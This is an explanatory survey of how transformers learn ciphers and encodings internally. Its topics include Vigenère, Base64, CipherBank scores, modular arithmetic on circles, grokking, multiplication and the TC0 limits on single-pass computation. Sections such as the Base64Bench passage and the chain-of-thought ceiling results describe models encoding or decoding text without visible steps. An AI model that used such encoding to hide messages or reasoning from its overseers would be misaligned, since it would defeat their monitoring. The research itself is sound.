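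A model can guess the original order more easily when the reordering is local than when it is arbitrary. A window of three tokens has only six possible orders, and usually only one or two of them make sense, so a reader can turn "his cleans He" into "He cleans his" without knowing the rule. A sentence of twelve different tokens has about 479 million orders. Even a short sentence can be ambiguous. For example, "paid Anna Ben" could be "Anna paid Ben" or "Ben paid Anna". When grammar and meaning leave several options, a model needs the exact source position of each token. Context doesn't help with a password or a string of random digits, even in a window of three.

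### Vigenère as a set of tables

A Vigenère cipher leaves the letters in order and changes the table from one to the next. If x(i) is the letter at position i, and the keyword has m letters with values K(0) to K(m − 1), the cipher letter is

y(i) = x(i) + K(i mod m), wrapping round at 26

With a fixed keyword of m letters, this cipher rotates through m substitution tables. The keyword DOG shifts letters 0, 3, 6 and so on by 3, letters 1, 4, 7 and so on by 14, and the remaining letters by 6. Instead of adding the shift to each letter, a network can store one combined table with 26·m entries, or 78 for DOG, and look up each letter together with i mod m, where i is the letter's position. Each entry appears in about 1/m as many training examples as in a single-table cipher, so a longer keyword needs more data.

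The position signal now has to supply i mod m. A position vector that goes round a circle once every m letters does this exactly, because positions that share a keyword letter then have the same vector. Without such a circle, the network can still learn which table belongs to each position it sees in training, but it needs a separate entry for each one.

Decoding depends on the count staying correct. LETTER becomes OSZWSX under the key DOG, but if a stray X gets in at the front, the receiver decodes XOSZWSX as UAMWIMU, using the wrong table for every letter after the X. If three stray letters got in instead, the count would be off by a full cycle, and LETTER would decode correctly after them.

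A chatbot faces the same difficulty in normal use. The ciphertext may start anywhere in the prompt, so the model has to find its first letter and count from there. Many versions of the cipher also skip spaces and punctuation. The model's position signal counts tokens, so the model has to add up the letters in the preceding tokens to find its place in the keyword. Korrapati and colleagues avoided this because their network used one token per letter and their texts had no spaces or punctuation.

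Counting tokens seems easier than counting other units. In another experiment, Kallini and colleagues moved the marker for singular or plural to four places after the verb. GPT-2 learned this better when the places were counted in tokens than in words. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, the token version raised the perplexity of the 3-billion-weight Llama by 0.2 percent and the word version by 13.2 percent.

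Recurrent networks, an older kind of network, can count positions in their memory, a vector they update after reading each symbol. *Learning the Enigma with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) trained such networks on polyalphabetic ciphers, which use multiple tables and include Vigenère and the German Enigma machine. The networks needed more memory when the cipher's rule depended more strongly on time. The approach was powerful but inefficient, since cracking the original Enigma took fewer computations than one forward pass of the network.

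### Pretraining on enciphered text

Kobashi, Uchiyama and colleagues (2025), in *Crypto-LLM*, tested whether a model could learn something useful for English from text enciphered with a repeating key. They wanted to train on private documents without the model memorising names and other details. They used a Llama 3 design with 551 million weights and trained it first on about 7.8 billion tokens of enciphered web text, then on 2.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The cipher shifted upper- and lower-case letters through a combined alphabet of 52 and left digits, spaces and punctuation unchanged. They trained separate models for keys of length 1 (a Caesar cipher), 10 and 100.

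Each cipher had its own tokenizer, which affects how to read the results. With a key of length 1, each word always has the same enciphered form, so the tokenizer can find the same common chunks as in English. It used 0.229 tokens per character, close to the 0.228 for plain text. With a key of length 10, a frequent word like "the" can appear in ten forms, depending on where it falls in the key, and each form is rarer. That tokenizer needed 0.304 tokens per character, and the one for a key of length 100 needed 0.412.

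During the first stage, the error of the length-1 model fell almost exactly as it did for a model trained on plain text. The error of the other two fell more slowly at first but ended lower than the plain model's. Kobashi and colleagues see the lower error as a sign that the models learned the more complex patterns. However, the error is an average per token, and a text under the length-100 key has about 1.8 times as many tokens as the plain text. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so a lower error per token doesn't mean that the model predicts the text better.

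After the second stage, the researchers tested the models on seven sets of English questions. The table gives the average accuracy across all seven, the average without the yes-or-no test BoolQ, and the accuracy on ARC-easy, a set of simple science questions.

| First stage of training | All seven tests | Without BoolQ | ARC-easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 42.8% | 39.7% | 53.1% |
| Key of length 1 | 37.5% | 36.1% | 45.7% |
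| Key of length 10 | 37.5% | 35.0% | 41.5% |
| Key of length 100 | 34.8% | 34.2% | 40.0% |
| None | 34.8% | 33.2% | 36.5% |
| Guessing at random | 35.7% | 33.3% | 25.0% |

Without BoolQ, the average benefit shrinks steadily as the key gets longer, though a little remains even at length 100. ARC-easy, the test furthest above chance, shows the same order. With BoolQ included, the keys of length 1 and 10 helped equally and the key of length 100 didn't help at all. But these scores are close to chance, and BoolQ distorts them. Guessing gives 50 percent on BoolQ, while the length-10 model got 52.6 percent and the length-100 model got 38.7 percent.

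Some of what the models learned from enciphered text therefore carried over to English, but much less than from plain text, and very little of it was specific content. On a test of picking the right name for a sentence from 1,000 candidates, the plain-text model was correct 6.8 percent of the time. The three models trained on enciphered text scored 1.6, 1.1 and 0.7 percent, in order of key length, and the model without a first stage scored 0.4 percent. None of these tests measured whether a model could decipher its training text, so they are better evidence about transfer than about whether the models learned the Vigenère rule.

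### Base64 and shifting boundaries

Base64 has no key. A computer stores each ordinary English letter as one byte, which is eight bits. Base64 takes three bytes at a time, joins them into 24 bits, and cuts these into four groups of six. Each group is a number from 0 to 63 and gets a character from a fixed list, which starts with the capital letters. The first half of LETTER works like this:

| Stage | Result |
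|---|---|
| Letters | L, E, T |
| Bytes | 01001100, 01000101, 01010100 |
| Groups of six bits | 010011, 000100, 010101, 010100 |
| Numbers | 19, 4, 21, 20 |
| Characters | T, E, V, U |

In Base64, LETTER becomes TEVUVEVS. As with a Vigenère key of length 3, adding a letter at the front changes everything after it: ALETTER becomes QUxFVFRFUg==, where the equals signs pad the last group. A word can therefore appear in three forms, depending on where it starts. Each output character depends on at most two input letters, so a network that tracks the position in the three-letter cycle can do the conversion with a few small tables. *Base64Bench*, a benchmark posted on LessWrong, describes the overlap between characters as particularly difficult for models that read tokens, because the boundaries of tokens, bytes and six-bit groups don't line up.

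The project began after Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to invent a transcript of an AI agent at work. The transcript included the supposed output of a program that encoded a message in base64, although no program had run. When decoded, most of the message was correct. The errors were mainly in a long random key, but some long stretches of the key were also right. The benchmark gave models no tools and little or no room for written reasoning, and the best models could still encode and decode random strings of medium length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, both since replaced by newer models, did clearly better than the others.

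A model can't have memorised random strings whole, so the results suggest that these models had learned at least part of the conversion as a general rule. With ordinary text, a model can also correct its mistakes by guessing. A reader of *Base64Bench* gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a damaged passage that an ordinary decoding program would turn partly into gibberish. The model recovered most of the text and fixed some of the spelling mistakes, but changed the garbled word CTENIDAE, a family of spiders, into CANDIDATE.

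### Accuracy by cipher in CipherBank

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of cipher in one test. It used 262 short texts, written to resemble private records, and enciphered each in nine ways. A model saw three plain texts with their ciphertexts and had to work out the rule, then decipher a new text with no wrong characters. The table gives the percentage of texts that each of four models, out of the 18 tested, got right.

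| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o (August 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROT13 | 83.2 | 59.9 | 73.3 | 38.2 |
| Atbash (alphabet reversed) | 75.2 | 79.0 | 58.8 | 3.1 |
| Vigenère | 1.9 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Whole text reversed | 63.9 | 14.9 | 10.7 | 25.2 |
| Neighbouring characters swapped | 6.9 | 32.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Letters rotated within each word | 39.1 | 29.9 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

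These models date from 2024 and the first weeks of 2025, and far more capable ones have replaced them, so the scores don't show what models can do now. The scores also don't isolate in-weights computation, because models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write out long reasoning before they answer, and because a failure may mean that a model never identified the cipher. When the prompt named the algorithm, DeepSeek-R1's score rose by 31.8 points but Claude's rose by only 5.3.

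Swapping neighbours probably scores low, even though each character moves only one place, because it moves the spaces and breaks up familiar tokens. For example, "Peter was born" becomes "ePet raw sobnr". Reversal keeps the letters of each word together. Familiarity with the encoding probably matters too. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that models mainly deciphered schemes that are common in their pretraining data. On Atbash, GPT models often produced text close to the original but got details wrong.

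Li and colleagues saw the same tendency to guess. Models sometimes replaced a word with a synonym, which no letter-by-letter rule could produce, and they often got names wrong. To see how much the models relied on context, the researchers added noise to the 40 most predictable texts and kept the ciphers the same. Claude's accuracy fell from 59.2 to 25.1 percent, and the accuracy of o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, fell from 24.3 to 5.8 percent. A model that applied the rule exactly to every character would have done equally well on both versions.

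## Encodings that need modular arithmetic

A network can store a Vigenère cipher with a fixed keyword as a few substitution tables. If the keyword changes between messages, the network has to combine each letter with a key letter that it reads from the input, using addition that wraps around at 26. This is called addition modulo 26, and 26 is the modulus.

### When a table gets too big

A network may be able to handle a changing keyword by memorizing a larger table. There are 26 × 26 = 676 pairs of message letter and key letter, and every pair would appear many times in a few million letters of training text. An affine cipher with a changing key has 12 possible multipliers and 26 shifts, so its table for all 26 letters has 12 × 26 × 26 = 8,112 entries. Musawi and Lu describe the Caesar cipher with an unfamiliar shift as a test of arithmetic, but a network that has trained on every shift could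 pass it from memory.

The table grows quickly when each output letter depends on more inputs. The Hill cipher splits the text into blocks and computes each cipher letter as a weighted sum of the letters in its block, modulo 26. Suppose the blocks have two letters, with weights 3 and 3 for the first cipher letter and 2 and 5 for the second. LE is 11 and 4, so the first sum is 3·11 + 3·4 = 45, which is 19 modulo 26, and the second is 2·11 + 5·4 = 42, which is 16. LE becomes TQ, and LETTER becomes TQKDLP. If the weights change with every message, each cipher letter depends on two letters and two weights, which makes 456,976 combinations. With blocks of four letters, there are about 209 billion.

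Decoding an autokey cipher has the same problem if the model must give a late letter without writing out the earlier ones. The last letter of LETTER is a sum of seven terms, which have about eight billion possible combinations. No training set covers them all, so the network has to learn a method that works on combinations that aren't in its training data.

### Adding letters as angles

*An Introduction to Discrete Mathematics* (2026) pictures the Caesar cipher as a clock with 26 letters in place of the hours. Small networks trained on modular addition learn a similar method, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as rotating points on a circle. Each number becomes an angle, a full turn represents the modulus, and adding the angles adds the numbers. The sum wraps around without an extra step because 370 degrees is the same angle as 10 degrees.

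For a modulus of 26, let w be 360/26 degrees, or about 13.85 degrees. The network represents the number a by the point (cos wa, sin wa). It has only these coordinates to work with, so it gets the coordinates of the sum from the standard identities for adding angles:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

It then gives every candidate answer c the score

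cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c equals a + b modulo 26. The right-hand side is a dot product between the point for the sum and the point for c, and a transformer's output step already computes a dot product for every candidate token.

For example, to add the key letter O (14) to the message letter T (19), the network starts with the points at 193.8 and 263.1 degrees, which are (−0.97, −0.24) and (−0.12, −0.99). The angle-addition identities give (−0.12, 0.99), the point at 96.9 degrees. This is seven letters after A, so the answer is H. Ordinary arithmetic gives the same result, since 19 + 14 = 33 and 33 − 26 = 7. To decipher, the network only has to reverse the sign of the key letter's sine, which subtracts the angle instead of adding it.

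As with positions, neighbours are hard to tell apart on a single circle because their scores are so close. G and I both score 0.97. Networks again use several circles at once. On circle k, each step of one letter turns the point k times as far as it does on circle 1. If a network adds up the scores from circles 1, 5 and 7, H gets 3.00 and the highest-scoring wrong letter gets 1.57.

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) locates these steps in one transformer. The embedding selects a few circles, which differ between training runs. The attention and feed-forward steps compute the coordinates of the sum, and the last part of the feed-forward step and the output matrix compare the sum with each candidate. The identities require products of two inputs, which a network can build from sums and squares, since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

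The same method can work for multiplication modulo a prime number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which include every number from 1 to 6. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses this fact for the prime 113, where multiplication becomes addition modulo 112. A network can therefore multiply by adding angles if its embedding places the numbers around the circle in order of their exponents.

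### Grokking

Interest in this mechanism began with a puzzling result. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) recounts that researchers in 2022 trained transformers on small sets of modular sums and found that, after many training steps, the networks abruptly went from failing on new sums to solving them perfectly. The networks had memorized their training sums long before. This delayed generalization is known as grokking.

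Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the angle mechanism in 2023, and *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) followed their set-up to train five one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113. Each network made 60,000 passes through 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The error on the remaining pairs fell sharply after about a third of the training, and all five networks ended with 100 percent accuracy.

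*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a partial explanation of how training finds the circles. It derives the gradients for a simple network whose neurons square their inputs. The gradient on a neuron's output weights at each frequency is proportional to the squared strength of its input weights at that frequency. A frequency that starts slightly stronger by chance therefore grows faster than the others, which would explain why different training runs settle on different circles.

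### How pretrained models add

A pretrained language model can add ordinary numbers before any fine-tuning on a cipher. Zhou, Fu and colleagues found in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) that these models represent numbers on circles. Slow circles, which take many steps to go round, give the rough size of the answer, and fast ones determine details such as whether it is odd or even. Models trained on addition from scratch used only the slow circles and were less accurate, but starting them with a pretrained model's token embeddings restored the accuracy.

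These circles suit decimal numbers and don't match the modulus of a cipher. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It could have moved six places round a circle of twelve instead, since *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) had found that models arrange months and weekdays in circles.

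They showed this by copying part of the model's internal vectors from one question into another. When they copied the sum from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Their circles have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and none has a period of 7, 12 or 24.

Llama is weak at converting the sum back to a month. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but its accuracy fell to 55 percent for larger sums. For hours of the day, accuracy fell from 100 to 60.6 percent. Llama had often computed the sum correctly even when its answer was wrong. On the month questions it got wrong, copying its internal sum into an addition problem produced the right number 63 percent of the time. Llama did even worse when the question was written as explicit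 modular addition, with moduli of 7, 12 and 24.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested how far fine-tuning corrects this. They trained small additions to the same model's weights on month questions with sums up to 24, then tested it on sums up to 96. Accuracy over the whole range rose from 36.3 to 71.9 percent. Fine-tuning removed almost all errors within the training range and helped with sums from 25 to 36, but gains were smaller for larger sums. The circles with decimal periods became clearer, while those with other periods hardly changed, so the model had improved its old method rather than learned to add on a circle of twelve.

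Clearer circles alone don't explain the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied only the cleaned-up circles into the original model, its accuracy rose by one point, to 37.3 percent. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' vectors differed most recovered most of the gain. This fits the finding that Llama's sums were often right before fine-tuning, and suggests that much of the improvement came from converting those sums into months more accurately.

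A letter cipher with a changing key poses the same difficulty. A model that adds 19 and 14 in decimal gets 33 and still has to turn that into H. Fine-tuning can teach this conversion for the sums that occur in training. Two letters can only add up to a number from 0 to 50, so the task is much easier than in ciphers that sum many letters.

### Adding many numbers

Until recently, networks could add only a few numbers when the modulus was large. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024) report that the best earlier results they found were for at most six numbers and moduli of at most 1,000. They wanted networks to add more numbers with larger moduli because attacks on learning with errors, a problem that new encryption standards are based on, depend on such sums.

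They trained a separate four-layer transformer for each combination of list length and modulus, using 10 million different examples and about three hours on one graphics processor. The network received each number as a point on a circle and gave its answer as another point, so it didn't have to learn that representation. With ordinary random lists of 16 numbers modulo 257, its error was within 0.5 percent of the modulus on 1.3 percent of lists, close to the 1 percent expected from guessing.

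Replacing a varying share of the numbers in the training lists with zeros solved the problem. Some lists then had only one or two numbers to add, although full or nearly full lists were still the most common. On ordinary random lists of 16 numbers, the trained network's error was at most 0.5 percent of the modulus 99.8 percent of the time. With 128 numbers, it was this accurate 96.1 percent of the time for a modulus of 257 and 93.3 percent for 974,269. The network learned to add short lists first and longer ones later. It didn't grok, because it saw far too small a fraction of the possible lists to memorise them.

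These scores count near misses as correct. An answer can be off by one for a modulus of 257, and by almost 5,000 for a modulus of 974,269. That may be good enough for attacking learning with errors, but in a letter cipher an answer that is off by one gives the wrong letter.

Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, also measured exact answers. They object to training with the zeros because the training lists then differ from the test lists. Modulo 113, for instance, 75 percent of random lists of 32 numbers contain no zero. Their method leaves the lists unchanged and changes some of the answers instead. For a random share of the training examples, usually between 10 and 40 percent, the correct answer is the sum modulo a multiple of the real modulus.

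If the real modulus is 26, the larger one might be 5 × 26 = 130. The letters of LETTER add up to 74, which is 22 modulo 26 but 74 modulo 130. The sum of 16 random letters averages 200, which wraps around almost eight times modulo 26 but only once or twice modulo 130. Fewer wraps make the sum easier to learn because it behaves more like ordinary addition. Reducing the larger modulus's answer, 74, modulo 26 gives the real answer, 22. During testing, the network answers only for the real modulus.

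The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers after training on one million examples. In the token version, the network has to learn from scratch how the numbers relate to each other, as a language model would with unfamiliar symbols. In the angle version, the network receives the numbers as points on a circle.

| Numbers added | Modulus | Tokens, larger modulus | Tokens, zeros | Angles, larger modulus | Angles, zeros |
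|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31 | 99.4 | 98.6 | – | – |
| 16 | 31 | 98.9 | 80.7 | – | – |
| 32 | 31 | 96.5 | 38.7 | – | – |
| 16 | 97 | 81.9 | 1.1 | 99.9 | 92.6 |
| 32 | 97 | 62.2 | 1.0 | 99.6 | 81.1 |
| 16 | 257 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 99.4 | 63.8 |
| 32 | 257 | 12.6 | 0.3 | 88.5 | 44.9 |
| 64 | 257 | – | – | 81.1 | 23.4 |
| 64 | 433 | – | – | 53.8 | 11.4 |

In the token version, a larger modulus lowers the score more than a longer list does. Doubling the list from 16 to 32 numbers lowers the score by 2.4 points at a modulus of 31, while raising the modulus from 31 to 97 lowers it by 17 points. A 26-letter alphabet is at the easy end of this range. The comparison with the zeros method is uneven because Saxena and colleagues gave that method ten times as many examples. In a test with 128 numbers modulo 974,269, where answers within 5 percent of the modulus counted as correct, the zeros method scored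 9.5 percent with one million examples, which is no better than guessing, and 93.9 percent with ten million. The larger-modulus method scored 97.0 percent with one million.

Kikuchi and colleagues argue that both methods work by reducing the number of wraps. An earlier experiment by Saxena and colleagues makes this doubtful for the zeros. Accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the zeros with another fixed number, such as 160 for a modulus of 257, even though such a number doesn't reduce the wraps much. The zeros may therefore help mainly because they leave fewer varying numbers to add.

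Sums of products are harder to learn. Saxena and colleagues trained networks to multiply pairs of numbers and add the results, as a Hill cipher does, with a key that changes with every message. With four products, the networks' answers were off by no more than 1 percent of the modulus every time for a modulus of 97, 30 percent of the time for 257, and 3 percent of the time for 3,329. Guessing would succeed 2 percent of the time. With eight products, the success rate for a modulus of 97 fell to 78 percent. Small Hill ciphers with a changing key therefore look learnable, but the difficulty rises steeply with block size.

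### The middle digits of a product

Ordinary multiplication of long numbers also combines many products, and researchers have studied in detail why networks fail at it. Take 47 × 36. The last digit comes from 7 × 6 = 42, so we write 2 and carry 4. The next digit comes from 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 + 4 = 49, so we write 9 and carry 4. Then 4 × 3 + 4 = 16 supplies the remaining digits, and the answer is 1692. In general, if a(i) and b(j) are the digits counted from the right, starting at 0, then the running sum for digit k of the answer is

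S(k) = Σ a(i)·b(j) over all pairs with i + j = k, plus the carry from digit k − 1

Digit k is S(k) modulo 10, and the carry is S(k)/10 rounded down. Since each carry depends on the digits before it, digit k depends on every product with i + j ≤ k. For two four-digit numbers, digit 3 depends on ten products and digit 6 on all sixteen.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small transformer, with two layers and four attention heads in each, from scratch on 80,800 such problems. It wrote each answer from the last digit to the first, the easier order because carries move that way. When the training data contained only questions and answers, less than 1 percent of its answers were entirely correct, although about 81 percent of the individual digits were. Training for longer or using twelve layers made no difference.

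The network learned the first digit and the last two digits of the answer almost immediately, and the third from last later. It never learned the four digits in between. Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a question at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the failed network, some of the question digits that determine the middle digits of the answer had no effect on them. Bai and colleagues call this link between one answer digit and many separate question digits a long-range dependency.

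The networks that succeeded were the same size and had the same questions. Bai and colleagues trained one of them with implicit chain of thought, a method from *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). At first, each training example included the written working between the question and the answer. After every pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until none was left and the network had to do the whole calculation internally. This network got 100 percent of the test problems right after 13 passes.

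Another network was trained without any written working, but with an auxiliary loss, a second error measure that training reduces along with the first. This loss measured the error of a simple readout that predicted the running sum S(k) from the network's internal vectors at each digit of the answer. The network reached 99 percent accuracy. Both methods are forms of intermediate supervision, or training on the correct intermediate values of a calculation as well as its final answer.

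The running sum probably helps because it rewards partial progress. If a network has learned to compute nine of the ten products behind a digit, the missing one can still change that digit to almost anything, so the network's prediction is hardly better than before and the gradient provides little useful signal. Its prediction of the running sum, by contrast, gets more accurate with each product it includes.

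Bai and colleagues also found how the network trained with implicit chain of thought does the calculation. In the first layer, each attention head combines one pair of digits and stores information about their product at some position in the text. When the network writes a digit of the answer, the second layer collects the products it needs from those positions. The final layer represents the digits on circles with periods of 10, 5 and 2, much like the circles for modular addition. The failed network shows no such pattern.

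In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that the long-range dependency isn't inherent to multiplication. Wei arranged the products of the binary digits in a grid, so that each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights learned this step from numbers of two to six binary digits and then multiplied much longer ones perfectly. But the grid already contains all the products, and the training data included the correct intermediate states. The network also repeats its step more often for longer numbers, whereas a transformer's forward pass has a fixed number of layers. Wei's result shows that multiplication is easy for a network that can take many small steps, but not that a transformer could learn it in one pass from answers alone.

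The score of less than 1 percent is also specific to small networks trained from scratch. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), a pretrained GPT-2 Small fine-tuned on answers alone solved 29 percent of four-digit problems but only 1 percent of five-digit ones. Wei cites another group that raised accuracy on five-digit problems from 0 to 99.9 percent by combining training techniques such as reversing the digits and starting with short numbers. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda found in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) that Qwen3.5-397B, a far larger and more recent model, got 90.6 percent of four-digit products right without written steps when the prompt included ten solved examples.

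### Modular exponentiation

RSA, a widely used encryption system, uses modular exponentiation, written aᵇ mod c, which raises a to the power b and keeps the remainder after dividing by c. For example, 3⁴ is 81, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 26, so 3⁴ mod 26 is 3. Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, trained small four-layer transformers on this operation, with a and b up to a million and c up to 100. Each of the 2,500 rounds of training used 300,000 new examples.

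The results depended mostly on how the researchers chose the training numbers. When they drew a and b evenly from the whole range, the network got 13 percent of the test problems right. When they made small numbers much more common, it got 80 percent right, even though most test numbers were large.

Practice on small numbers seems to have contributed more to the improvement than a better balance among the answers did, much as short lists helped the networks that learned to add. Africa and colleagues credit the balance, because evenly drawn numbers produce too many small remainders. But when they made all the answers equally common and still drew a and b evenly, accuracy reached only 28 percent, which suggests that balance is a minor factor.

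The network learned the moduli in groups. Between rounds 1,725 and 1,750, its accuracy on 23, 46, 69 and 92, all multiples of 23, rose from about 20 to 100 percent. The researchers take this as a sign that the network had learned a mathematical rule that these moduli share. One plausible candidate is that the powers of a number repeat every 22 steps for all four moduli, so a network that can find the remainder of the exponent b after division by 22 has much of what it needs for each of them. However, when the researchers looked for number properties such as divisibility in the network's embeddings, they found no clear pattern.

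At one stage of training, when the correct answer was 91, the network always answered 19 for common kinds of input and usually answered 1 for unusual ones. The researchers think 1 was its default answer for unfamiliar inputs.

The successful network generalized to new values of a and b, but it was tested only on moduli that had appeared in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could handle a new modulus. Small moduli also make a shortcut possible. For a modulus of 23, the answer depends almost entirely on the remainders when a is divided by 23 and b by 22, so a network that can find both remainders could look up the answer in a table of about 500 entries. RSA moduli have hundreds of digits, so such a table would be impossibly large.

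## What a single forward pass can compute, and why strong ciphers are not excluded

A well-known theorem shows that a transformer's forward pass can only compute functions in TC0, a class of functions that shallow circuits can handle. This probably limits what models can do without written steps, but it doesn't rule out AES and other strong ciphers, even though these ciphers put their input through many rounds of scrambling and a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

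### Circuits of constant depth

A circuit consists of gates, each of which reads some bits and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates at the same depth can work simultaneously, so depth counts the steps that must happen in sequence. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so a task that covers all lengths needs a family of circuits, one for each length n.

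A function is in TC0 if it can be computed by a family of circuits, one for each input length n, whose depth is the same for every n and whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. The circuits can use NOT gates, which take one input bit, and AND, OR and majority gates, which take any number. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

Majority gates make it possible to count. If we add two constant 1s to five inputs, a majority gate outputs 1 when at least two of the original five are 1. Other constants give gates T(k) that test for "at least k ones" for any k. To find whether the number of ones is odd, a circuit can compute all these gates at once and then combine them:

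T(1) − T(2) + T(3) − T(4) + …

If three inputs are 1, then T(1), T(2) and T(3) are 1 and the rest are 0, so the result is 1. With four ones, the result is 0. Parity therefore needs only two layers of counting gates, however long the input. Removing majority gates from TC0 leaves a smaller class called AC0, which can't compute majority.

Shallow circuits can also do a lot of arithmetic. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, lists adding n numbers, multiplying n numbers and division among the operations in TC0, even when the numbers have polynomially many bits in n. Because division also gives remainders, long modular sums, Hill ciphers and four-digit multiplication are all in TC0, so the limits of TC0 can't explain why networks have trouble learning them.

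### The bound on transformers

Chiang's theorem concerns a transformer with a fixed number of layers and ordinary softmax attention, which converts scores into weights using exponentials. Each number in the network may have a precision of up to some power of n bits, where n is the length of the input. Under these assumptions, a TC0 family computes everything that the transformer can compute in one forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved this in 2023 for a precision proportional to log n. The proof replaces each part of the network with a small circuit:

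1. The attention scores are sums of products, which are on the list above.
2. The exponentials are infinite series. A circuit can cut each series short and still get enough correct digits.
3. The weighted average over all positions requires a sum of n numbers, which may differ enormously in size. Chiang groups numbers of similar size, adds each group exactly, and shows that only the two largest groups can affect the rounded total.
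4. The feed-forward step again consists of sums, products and comparisons.
5. Each of these circuits has constant depth. Stacking them for a fixed number of layers gives a deeper circuit, but its depth still doesn't depend on n.

The precision of a transformer's numbers determines which class applies. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer whose numbers have a fixed number of bits can only compute functions in AC0. Real models use a fixed number, usually 16 or 32. But as Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, such a model can't spread its attention evenly over an ever-longer text, so theorists usually let the precision grow with log n, where n is the text's length. For a text of a million tokens, log n is about 20 bits.

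The bound is also close to exact. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with log n precision can compute every function in TC0 if their vectors can grow with input length. So if a cipher is in TC0, some transformer can compute it.

### Tracking five objects

Some tasks seem to need more successive steps as the input gets longer. A standard example is tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements. Suppose p moves the first object to third place, and q moves the third object to the end. Starting from ABCDE, p gives BCADE and then q gives BCDEA. In the opposite order, q gives ABDEC and then p gives BDAEC. Because the order matters, counting how often p and q occur isn't enough to determine the final arrangement.

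Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways. Half of these, including p and q, can be done with an even number of swaps, and together they form the alternating group A5. In the word problem for A5, the input is a sequence of n rearrangements from this group, and the answer is the single rearrangement with the same overall effect.

Following the sequence one rearrangement at a time takes n steps. Combining neighbours in pairs is quicker, turning 128 rearrangements into 64, then 32, and so on down to one after seven rounds. The number of rounds still grows with n, but only as log n. Circuits with depth proportional to log n and at most two inputs per gate define the class NC1, which contains all of TC0.

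David Barrington proved in 1989 that every problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a word problem for A5, so if a TC0 family could solve this word problem, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most theorists believe they are different, which would mean no fixed-depth transformer can solve the word problem at every length. Chiang gives another equally hard problem, deciding whether a formula such as "(0 and not 1) or (not 0 and 1)" is true.

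Other groups are easier. For addition modulo 60, which also has 60 elements, order doesn't matter, so counting is enough. For some groups where order does matter, the computation can still be broken down into a few stages of counting. A5 is the smallest group for which this is impossible.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit, because each written token adds a forward pass. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything a circuit with T gates can. For the word problem, the transformer can write the combined rearrangement after each element, which takes n steps.

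### Ceiling of a Task

A proof that no shallow circuit is always right leaves open how often one could be right. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, address this by defining a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on random inputs of length n:

ceiling = max over C of Pr[C(x) = y(x)]

Here x is the input, y(x) is the correct answer, and C ranges over circuits with the gates of TC0, a given constant depth and a size limited to a given power of n. For the word problem of A5, the ceiling on long inputs is practically 1/60, which is no better than guessing. With all 120 rearrangements, a circuit can compute whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which leaves 60 candidates and raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/120 to 1/60.

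The paper proves that if someone erases a model's chain of thought, or replaces it with text that doesn't depend on its content, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. The same limit applies to a model that has learned to reason internally and answers in one pass, however it was trained. Filler tokens don't help, since they only make the input longer.

To test this, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on word problems of 8 to 128 elements. Some networks had to answer without a chain of thought, although in training they received the correct running product at every position. On A5, they could follow a sequence only up to a point that depended on the number of layers:

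| Layers | Elements followed correctly | Accuracy on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 | Collapses at 16 elements |
| 4 | About 30 | Collapses at 64 elements |
| 8 | About 110 | Still 88.6% at 64 elements |

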